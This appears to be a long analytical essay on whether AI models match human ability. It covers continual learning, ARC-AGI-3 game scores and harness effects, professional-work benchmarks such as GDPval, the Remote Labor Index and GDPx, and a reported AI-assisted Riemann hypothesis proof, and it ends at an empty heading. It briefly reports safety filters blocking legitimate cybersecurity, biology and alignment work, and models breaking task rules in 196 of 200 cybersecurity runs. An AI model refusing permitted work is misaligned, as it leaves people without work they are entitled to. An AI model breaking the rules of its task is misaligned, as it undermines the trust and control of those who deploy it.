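The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known case for continual learning in 2025. His example is a child learning the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. If each pupil got only one attempt, and the teacher then wrote down what had gone wrong for the next pupil to read, nobody would learn to play, however good the instructions became. Patel thinks people are useful at work largely because they pick up small improvements as they practise, and that models which can't do this will remain hard to use as employees.

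Hendrycks and colleagues built a similar view into their test, on which GPT-5 scores zero for storing long-term memories. Their sample tasks include recalling the name of someone met the day before and laying out a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. They don't let the model use outside tools for these tasks. They call long context windows and searches "capability contortions", which use one strength to hide another weakness. They argue that long contexts take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and won't be enough for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information.

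The opposing view is that a test without tools measures the wrong thing. We judge a tax adviser's work with her files available, and a firm that hires an agent gets the harness as well as the model. It is also hard to say which aids count as contortions. Writing out the steps of a sum also makes up for a weakness, yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that can reason in writing before it answers. Dou and colleagues add that supplying knowledge as text lets a model specialise immediately, without the cost of retraining or the danger of overwriting old skills.

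If the standard is the quality of the work, the second group is right about how to test, because an agent with good notes might do everything the standard requires and still score zero when tested without them. The zero does show that GPT-5 itself retains nothing, which matters if notes turn out to be a poor substitute for built-in memory.

The evidence on this is mixed. Keeping earlier attempts in the context window raised a small model's success rate by more than 20 percentage points, while also training additional weights added only about two more. This is the strongest result in favor of notes and context. Hendrycks and colleagues had suggested a memory module much like those additional weights. Preserving GPT-6 Astra's reasoning between requests also greatly improved its score on ARC-AGI-3.

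Even with access to their whole history, models miss most of the possible gain, fail to revise conclusions that feedback has contradicted, and overlook instructions in their context. This evidence supports Patel's side, but it shows only that models learn badly from text, not that they would learn better through their weights. Better training in how to use a context might fix the same faults.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview that Khoja and Hiscott quote that models already learn within their context, that developers might train them specifically to do so, and that a model could even update its weights while it works. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models, and consider it the most uncertain of the remaining gaps. Tom's Guide reports that Demis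 Hassabis still listed it among the unsolved problems in April 2026.

Both sides make claims about months of work, but the longest series in these tests has only 100 related tasks. A fair trial would compare a new employee, an agent that keeps its notes, and an agent whose notes are erased every night, all working in the same office for a year.

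## Can the models solve kinds of problem they have not seen before?

"Any subject" includes subjects that didn't exist when a developer trained its model. If a government introduces a tax on packaging next year, a tax adviser will have to learn it without a textbook or court cases. On the best-known test of learning something new, the top score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to almost 100% in September, far above an average person's score. But each problem in that test takes people only minutes, while a new tax takes months to learn.

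### Skill and the ability to gain it

The AI researcher François Chollet distinguished intelligence from skill in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill is the result of this process. By this definition, the chess master in Chen and colleagues' example who learned in one year is more intelligent than the one who took ten, if both started with the same knowledge.

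He controls for experience because a system that can't generalise at all can still become highly skilled at almost anything with enough practice. This is an obvious worry about language models, which have read more than any person could.

Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, questions whether our everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. The standard doesn't depend on whether his definition is right, because in a subject that nobody has written about yet, a model has little to rely on except its ability to learn.

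### From coloured grids to games

Chollet's first test, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

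Some of that may come from practice. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think in which the puzzles were arrays of numbers and the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers have in ARC puzzles, so it had evidently seen many such puzzles.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 25 are public. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move by pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions, so it has to discover what each key does, which object it controls and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win.

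The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". The games rely only on things nearly everyone understands, such as the fact that an object still exists when something covers it. Each game starts with an easy level, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. To check that two games really differed, the designers asked whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

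### A bucket of paint

One public game, cd82, has six levels. The player has a container that can turn, and the top left corner shows a target pattern. A player who presses keys at random soon finds that one key turns the container and another dips it in paint. The difficult step is working out that the container's direction determines which side gets painted, so the player should turn it, dip it, and repeat until the result matches the target. The level then ends and a harder one begins.

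ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from spring 2026 played the game cd82. Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the container, and had detected the paint by its sixth, but it never combined these observations and scored 0%. GPT-5.5 treated the game as something like Flood-It, in which the player fills a board with colour. Eight of the eleven people who tried cd82 solved all of it, and two never got past the second level.

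The 160 recorded attempts in that analysis contain many such mistakes. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 moves by acting on the false belief that a click teleported its character. Each new level alters the problem the player has just solved, and the model couldn't adapt to the change. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but the model kept clicking on targets.

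GPT-6 Astra did much better at revising its ideas. In a maze game, where it could also write and run code, it began with a program for finding its way. It added combat rules when it met guards, then a model of how patrols move. It also wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

### How the moves become a score

For each level, ARC Prize counts the agent's moves, *a*, and compares them with a human baseline, *h*, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. The score is

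*S* = min[1.15, (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>]

The paper's equation caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow a score of 132%, but the text gives the limit as 115%. If people need 10 moves, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100%, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. But in official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent at five times the human median, so a completed level scores at least 4%.

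Later levels count for more. With *n* levels, level *l* has weight *l*, and the score for the game is

*E* = (1 × *S*<sub>1</sub> + 2 × *S*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n* × *S*<sub>n</sub>) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

A further cap stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by completing others in fewer moves. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes the first three in as many moves as a human scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many moves on each, it scores 10%.

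Low scores therefore make poor play look even worse than it was. An agent would score 0.5% if it solved only the introductory level of every five-level game and took nearly four times as many moves as people. The formula also counts only moves in the game, so the time a model spends thinking doesn't affect its score.

### From 0.5% to 100%

These are some of the results on private games. Until September, official scores came from the standard harness alone.

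| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Keeps the model's reasoning |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
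| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says results may come from either harness, so the November scores probably aren't comparable with Opus 5's. Claude Opus 5.5 had no score by 20 November.

Astra also needed little experience. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, when Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they learned to win, and admits it was wrong.

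### Why the harness added 37 points

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July. After every move, the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and the short notes in its visible replies. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit allows about 42 screens, while people need about 50 moves to complete a single late level of one public game.

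OpenAI changed both settings, so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games then rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people, because people who play these games remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The two settings contain nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness as well, because it allows different companies' models to be compared under identical conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

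The two Astra results suggest that it did poorly in the standard harness mainly because it had trouble deciding what to write down, and much less because it had trouble working out the rules. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings for how much it reasons, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. In the standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does so in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

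So the test measures at least two abilities, learning the rules of a game and knowing which discoveries will matter later. The second is also important in long jobs, as the trouble with summaries of old conversations shows, so the lower score shouldn't be dismissed as a technical fault.

The harness doesn't explain the progress since July, though, because Astra scored eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the gain because the two scores used different harnesses.

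A harness can also help a model in ways that shouldn't count as the model's own intelligence. Researchers at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The researchers' intelligence presumably contributed more to the 97.1% than the model's did.

### Do people really score 100%?

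ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the claim that humans score 100%. This means that every game was solved by someone, though not necessarily by everyone who tried it. About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much individuals varied. All ten players of one public game solved it, while only two of fourteen solved another. Across the 25 games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% under the official formula.

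The forum user momom2 puts the average human score between 40% and 80%, and calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers got an impressive number through selection. That is too harsh, since ARC Prize published the selection rule. But the slogan invites misunderstanding, and the same problem has come up before. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* mentions an independent study of an earlier set of ARC puzzles, in which crowd-workers averaged 64%. Ten workers were assigned to each puzzle, and at least one of them solved it in 99% of cases.

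People could probably do better than 48% if they cared more. The testers earned a fixed fee of over $100 for the session and only $5 more for each game they solved, and half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. But the private games are harder than the public ones, so the average there may be lower. Either way, Astra with its reasoning preserved scores well above the average tester and matches what ten testers could do between them.

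### Has the ability carried over to anything else?

Developers can train a model on imitations of a test, for example by having it generate thousands of similar games, solve them and learn from its solutions. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with the first two tests. It designed the private games in the third test to be unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of training less effective but doesn't rule it out.

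Moving from the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 to the games of ARC-AGI-3 is a test of transfer, and many models failed it. GPT-5.6 had 92.5% on the puzzles when it scored 7.78% on the games. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games. The standard harness may account for part of this gap, but even with its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol didn't reach 40% on the easier games. Since models could nearly master the puzzles and still do badly on the games, a model that nearly masters the games may still do badly on the next new kind of problem.

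Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. This is impressive, but the game is a sequel, and the training data could have included a lot about the original. Even the best models were also inconsistent across close variants of easy questions like the one about coffee mugs.

The models in Dou and colleagues' study had more trouble with invented rules, and usually made at least one mistake when applying the laws of an imaginary country. Those laws were written down but filled dozens of pages, whereas a game has a few rules that the player must discover. Models might be better at finding a handful of hidden rules than at applying hundreds of stated ones. Alternatively, the difference may reflect progress, because the models in that study were nearly a year older than Astra.

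### Eight minutes and six months

ARC Prize had warned at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, and it repeated this when Astra's score came within a rounding error of perfect. The games have a fixed goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had made a similar objection to Chollet's approach, that a test built around one class of puzzle may measure only aptitude for that class.

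The games are short, which is at least as serious a limit for this standard. People who solved one typically needed about eight minutes, and a working month is 1,200 times as long. The designers also removed almost everything that makes a new subject slow to learn, such as its vocabulary, its thousands of facts and its exceptions. The games show players when they have finished a level, but someone learning the packaging tax would get no such signal. She would have to read the law, guess how the tax office will interpret it, advise clients on that guess, and change the advice when the first rulings appear.

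Some of what the games test should still matter in other subjects. A model that mistakes new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris, would probably make the same kind of mistake elsewhere, for example by treating a new tax as if it were VAT. The models of spring 2026 had this fault, and Astra largely avoids it, at least in games. That removes one good reason to think models can't get started in a new subject, but it is weak evidence that they could master one.

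Developers can also deal with new subjects by waiting. Once enough people have written about the packaging tax, the next model can learn it in training, and new models now appear every few months. Waiting doesn't help with unpublished knowledge, such as a company's own methods or a client's peculiar accounts, which a new employee also has to learn from scratch.

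## Can the models do professional work in many fields?

Professional work covers many fields, and a single job can take days, so tests of it help show whether models can work in any subject and over long periods. The results vary greatly. In OpenAI's test, documents by GPT-5.2 Pro beat those of experienced professionals more than twice as often as they lost. On real freelance projects, the best model so far has produced acceptable work 15.8% of the time, and on a new set of harder tasks, every model scored zero in law. Much of this variation comes from the choice of tasks and the rules for grading them.

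### Documents from 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compares models with professionals in 44 occupations. These are the mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a price list while keeping to international health standards (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). The tasks take an expert seven hours on average, and the longest take weeks.

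The published scores cover 220 of these tasks, five for each occupation. A grader from the same occupation read the request and two unlabelled documents, one by a model and one by a professional, and decided which was better or called it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which document was the model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

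Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, where graders judged 47.6% of its documents at least as good as the professional's. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. A second professional as good as the first would win as often as she lost, so with 14% ties she would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro was therefore better than the professionals on these tasks. On Epoch AI's default measure, which counts only wins, the second professional would score 43%.

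Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Ignoring ties, we would see that rate if each grader picked the worse document 18% of the time. A model whose work was always worse would then win 18% of its comparisons, and one whose work was always better would win only 82%. Some of the disagreement probably reflects taste, but the scores are likely to understate large differences in either direction.

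The tasks are also easier to start than most office work. The request contains the full context, so nobody has to phone a colleague, use the company's own software or know how a particular client likes things done. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has now passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a newer model may have the benefit of hindsight.

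GDPval has only five tasks per occupation, so a model could lose every comparison in one occupation and hardly lower its total score. The benchmark is therefore poor evidence about any single profession, though it is good evidence about typical office documents.

### Two hundred and forty freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, most of them bought from people who work through the online marketplace Upwork. The projects span 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories, including architecture, product design, video, music and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the files needed and the freelancer's finished work. The freelancers reported an average of 28.9 hours per project, though half the projects took less than 11.5 hours. The average price was $633.

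Three evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

The best agent at launch, a commercial product called Manus, automated six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Many of the failures were crude. Agents handed in corrupted files, floor plans that didn't match the client's sketch, and in one case an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes.

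Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts Fable 5 at 16.1%. The index has 240 projects, so the standard error of Fable 5's score is a little over two percentage points, and its lead over the other two models is unlikely to be luck. Fable 5 is still first on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), but the leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better.

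Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from changes in the test conditions rather than from better models. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first tests had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. They now have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the result or the budget runs out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

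The evaluators in the original study agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. However, Mazeika and colleagues also audited every piece of work the evaluators had accepted, which makes it less likely that inadequate work was counted as successful.

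### Why the two tests disagree

The freelance projects take people about four times as long on average, but that can't explain most of the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that the models' success rates on these projects don't fall as the human time rises. The models fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and succeed at some that take a person hours, such as certain kinds of digital art. Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects, though, so a modest effect of length could be hard to see.

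A third test, APEX-Agents, supports this. It has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each of which takes an expert about two hours. In February the best model scored 30% on it, compared with 74% on GDPval, whose tasks take seven hours. The APEX-Agents tasks come with folders full of irrelevant files, and the writers revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

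The kind of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks require research and writing and usually result in an office document, while most of the freelance projects produce something to look at or listen to. One client wanted a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and another wanted an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for particular instruments. To do such work well, an agent has to see or hear what is wrong with its own draft, and models are still unreliable at interpreting pictures. But the few successes in the original study were mostly creative jobs, such as making sound effects for a game or designing a logo, along with some writing and data collection, so sound and pictures aren't difficult in themselves. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the failures to agents that couldn't check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development.

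The selection of projects probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they would across all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues left out back-end programming, which is writing the code behind a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't easily inspect it in a browser. Coding is one of the models' strengths. But they also left out tutoring, project management and other work with people, which could be harder for the models.

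The two tests also define success differently. A GDPval grader has to choose the better document even if a client would send both back, whereas a freelance project fails if the work isn't good enough to accept. In one freelance project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than those of earlier models, but a jeweller would have noticed the crude prongs holding the stone, and the work would not have been acceptable.

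### Eleven fields and a score of 12%

The research firm SemiAnalysis published a harder test on 2 November. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that GDPval was made before agents were very useful and that its tasks are inadequate for today's models. Their test covers eleven fields in which they expect AI to earn the most money soon: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, software engineering, AI alignment and using AI to improve AI. They deliberately omitted government, real estate and insurance.

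An agent has up to eight hours per task, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), and usually works in its developer's own harness. In the finance tasks, it has to find what it needs among thousands of files. These are the three best results, with the cost per success calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Score | Average cost per task | Cost per success |
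|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51 | about $430 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16 | about $150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $54 | about $560 |

Even $560 may be much less than a chip designer charges for a day. But an employer who uses Opus 5.5 gets about seven failures for every success, and has to pay somebody who can tell them apart.

Safety filters lowered some of these scores. Developers add these filters to stop models from helping with dangerous requests, but the filters sometimes block legitimate work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Without those three fields, Astra moves from third place to first. A blocked request doesn't show that the model can't do the work, though a biologist whose request is blocked still has to do the work herself.

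Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. The law scores suggest that the models can't match humans in every subject, but the strength of this evidence is hard to judge without knowing the number of tasks. With 20 tasks, for example, a model with a 10% chance of completing each one would still have about a 12% chance of failing them all.

Models pass some legal assignments in other tests. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test from the legal software company Harvey in which the model has to find facts in several documents and meet every requirement of a detailed brief. One material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the assignment's score to zero. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2. The zero in GDPx therefore applies to particular, very hard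 tasks, and doesn't mean that the models can't do any legal work.

Fourteen companies that sell training data to AI developers wrote the GDPx tasks. They employ people who know these fields, but they also benefit when a test reveals weaknesses that developers will pay to fix. Kan and colleagues write about the expertise needed to create tasks that the best models solve less than 20% of the time, so low scores were partly the aim. SemiAnalysis doesn't seem to have published a human baseline, so readers can't tell whether a good lawyer would score 90% or 10% on the legal tasks.

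In the alignment part of the test, the models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity runs, which would worry an employer whatever the human baseline turns out to be.

### Nine requirements out of ten

OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on work in ordinary computer programs. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.6% on it when only fully completed tasks counted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% for Astra, with about 40 minutes of work per task, but that score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Astra is a newer model and probably completes more tasks, but because the scoring differs, the two percentages don't show a threefold improvement.

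A partial-credit score can't be converted into a full-credit score. Suppose each task has ten requirements. An agent that meets nine in every task scores 90% with partial credit and 0% with full credit. An agent that meets all ten in 90% of tasks and none in the rest scores 90% under both rules. If OSWorld's tasks worked this way, Astra's 72.6% could correspond to a full-credit score anywhere from zero to 72.6%.

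Which requirement the agent misses matters even more to a client. In an invented example, a woman selling a rented flat wants a letter that explains her tax, which a tax adviser would charge £400 to write. The letter has ten requirements, including the right purchase price, the amount due, the payment deadline and a maximum length of three pages. One model writes a letter that is perfect except that it runs to four pages. Another keeps to three pages but gives a deadline that is a month too late.

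| Grading rule | Letter of four pages | Letter with the wrong deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit, all requirements equal | 90% | 90% |
| Full credit only | 0% | 0% |
| Comparison with an adviser's letter, as in GDPval | Could easily win | Should lose, but may win if the grader misses the date |
| Acceptable to a client and as good as the adviser's, as in the Remote Labor Index | Probably passes | Should fail, but may pass if nobody checks the date |
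| Value to the client if she relies on it | Almost £400 | Less than nothing if she pays late and gets a penalty |
| Value if an adviser checks and corrects it for £150 | £250 | £250 |

The two letters get the same score under both partial and full credit. A rubric that gave the deadline more weight would separate them, as would Harvey's rule about material errors if it were applied alone. Human judges can consider how serious a mistake is, but only if they find it. Evaluators of the freelance projects took about eleven minutes per comparison, which is enough time to notice that a video is far too short but may not be enough to find a wrong date on page two.

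Automatic judges aren't yet good enough to replace human evaluators. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until its scores for four older models matched the human evaluators' scores. The judge then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's freelance projects as acceptable, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one of those projects, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator alongside a crude, untextured 3D model, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to see the model's flaws.

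Another grading rule requires the model to succeed repeatedly. On AA-AnalystAgent, which tests whether a model can find the right figures in real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts. If every question were equally hard and mistakes were independent, the model would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt. The five-attempt score matters more to an employer who relies on the model every week than to a client who asks once.

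### Steps, errands and kindergartens

Agents' Last Exam consists of 122 multi-step professional assignments. Journal du Net's *Code, bureautique, recherche* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3%. OpenAI reports that on the test's partial-credit measure, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2.

The second comparison isn't quite fair, because Fable's score covers only 113 of the assignments. The leaderboard excluded nine in which another model had stepped in. But if Fable's score is around 59%, full marks on those nine would raise it by only about three points, so the missing assignments probably don't explain Astra's lead.

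OpenAI has also built a benchmark of everyday tasks such as shopping, budgeting and finding a flat. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*, the company surveyed about 4,000 people. About 100 users then wrote tasks, the personal details they would give the model, and criteria for a good result. They had to show that they could recognise a right answer. For example, someone who proposed a financial planning task should have worked with a financial adviser for several years.

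GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2, released nine months earlier. Astra scored 93.1% on finding a kindergarten after a move and 90.4% on planning meals for a parent newly diagnosed with diabetes. Ordinary adults do these tasks for themselves, and it would be useful to score them by the same criteria, since they might do better or worse than Astra.

### Which scores compare models with people?

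The published scores on GDPx, OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and the everyday tasks have no human baseline, so they show only how models compare with one another. The same is true of GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal successor to GDPval. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

Some scores with GDPval in their name no longer involve people. Artificial Analysis runs a version in which a model judges other models' work and the results become Elo ratings, like those of chess players. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* puts Claude Opus 5 at 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. These ratings don't show how either model compares with a human expert, since the gap could be the same whether both were far better or far worse than one.

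The original GDPval and the Remote Labor Index compare models with specialists, which is the harder reading of "as well as any human". GDPval suggests that by early 2026 models had passed the typical professional on clearly described office documents that take about a day. The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the claim that models match specialists in every field. Nobody has given its projects to a second group of freelancers, but a group as good as the first should match or beat the first group's work at least half the time. Fable 5 did so less than a third as often. An accountant would also fail most of these projects, so the result doesn't show that a model is less capable than any particular person.

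In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the newest, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its general index of capabilities. Epoch is a single employer with an unusual line of work, so the models might be more or less useful to other employers.

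## Can the models carry a research project through?

Research is a hard test of sustained work, because nobody knows beforehand which steps will matter or whether the question has an answer. In November 2026 a mathematician working with Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and specialists have since checked it by computer. In the same month, OpenAI estimated that its agents complete without help fewer than half of the tasks that take its researchers two to four hours. The models do best when a computer can check the result. They are weaker at choosing questions and judging answers, and people still do most of that work.

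### Six weeks on the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. If it is true, all the zeros of this function have a real part of ½, apart from some that mathematicians already understand.

One consequence is a guarantee about counting primes. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives the example of the first trillion whole numbers, where a standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes and misses by only 38,262. If the hypothesis is true, then for any *x* above 2,657 the formula misses by less than

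√*x* × ln *x* / 8π

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million. The actual error is much smaller, but the limit also applies to numbers far too large for anyone to check by counting.

Alpöge built on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 had proved a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov wanted to limit the number of solutions, *N*, that certain equations can have. He constructed a polynomial that has a zero at every solution and repeats each zero at least *m* times. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats, so

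*N* × *m* ≤ *D*

and *N* can't be more than *D*/*m*. Stepanov used derivatives to show that the zeros repeat. This doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge and Claude needed a substitute, and they used a long chain of transformations called theta lifts.

Accounts differ on who thought of the chain. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found it and Claude worked out how long it had to be. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude came up with it after Alpöge had steered the work towards the right setting. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

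A timeline that he says Claude compiled runs from 6 October to 16 November. An expert worked with Claude throughout those six weeks and could redirect it whenever it went wrong, so they don't show that Claude can work alone for that long. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement didn't say which version of Claude he used, so we can't credit the proof to Claude Opus 5.5 or any other public model.

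### What the checkers confirmed

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. He also produced a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long and he considered it unreadable.

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the theorem in the file, but a person has to check that this theorem is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the next day, addresses both points. The hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, and experts had vetted its wording. Two independent programs found that Alpöge's theorem matched the Mathlib version exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several proof checkers written in different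 programming languages accepted the proof.

A Lean proof could also include an unproved assumption as an axiom. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checked theorems include a more general version of the hypothesis, which covers related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

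After all this, a mistake seems very unlikely. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this isn't a sign of doubt. The institute considers awarding its $1 million prize only after a solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it.

Mathematicians trust the proof far more than they understand it so far. Alpöge says he isn't an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his own description of them "might make zero sense". The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that no researcher can check every result they need, so mathematicians tend to rely on authors they know and journals they trust. A formal proof solves that problem, but it doesn't explain why the theorem is true, which other mathematicians need to know to use the idea elsewhere.

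Work on an explanation has begun. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft guide to the methods. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length, so the model is evidently useful after the discovery too.

### Whose achievement is it?

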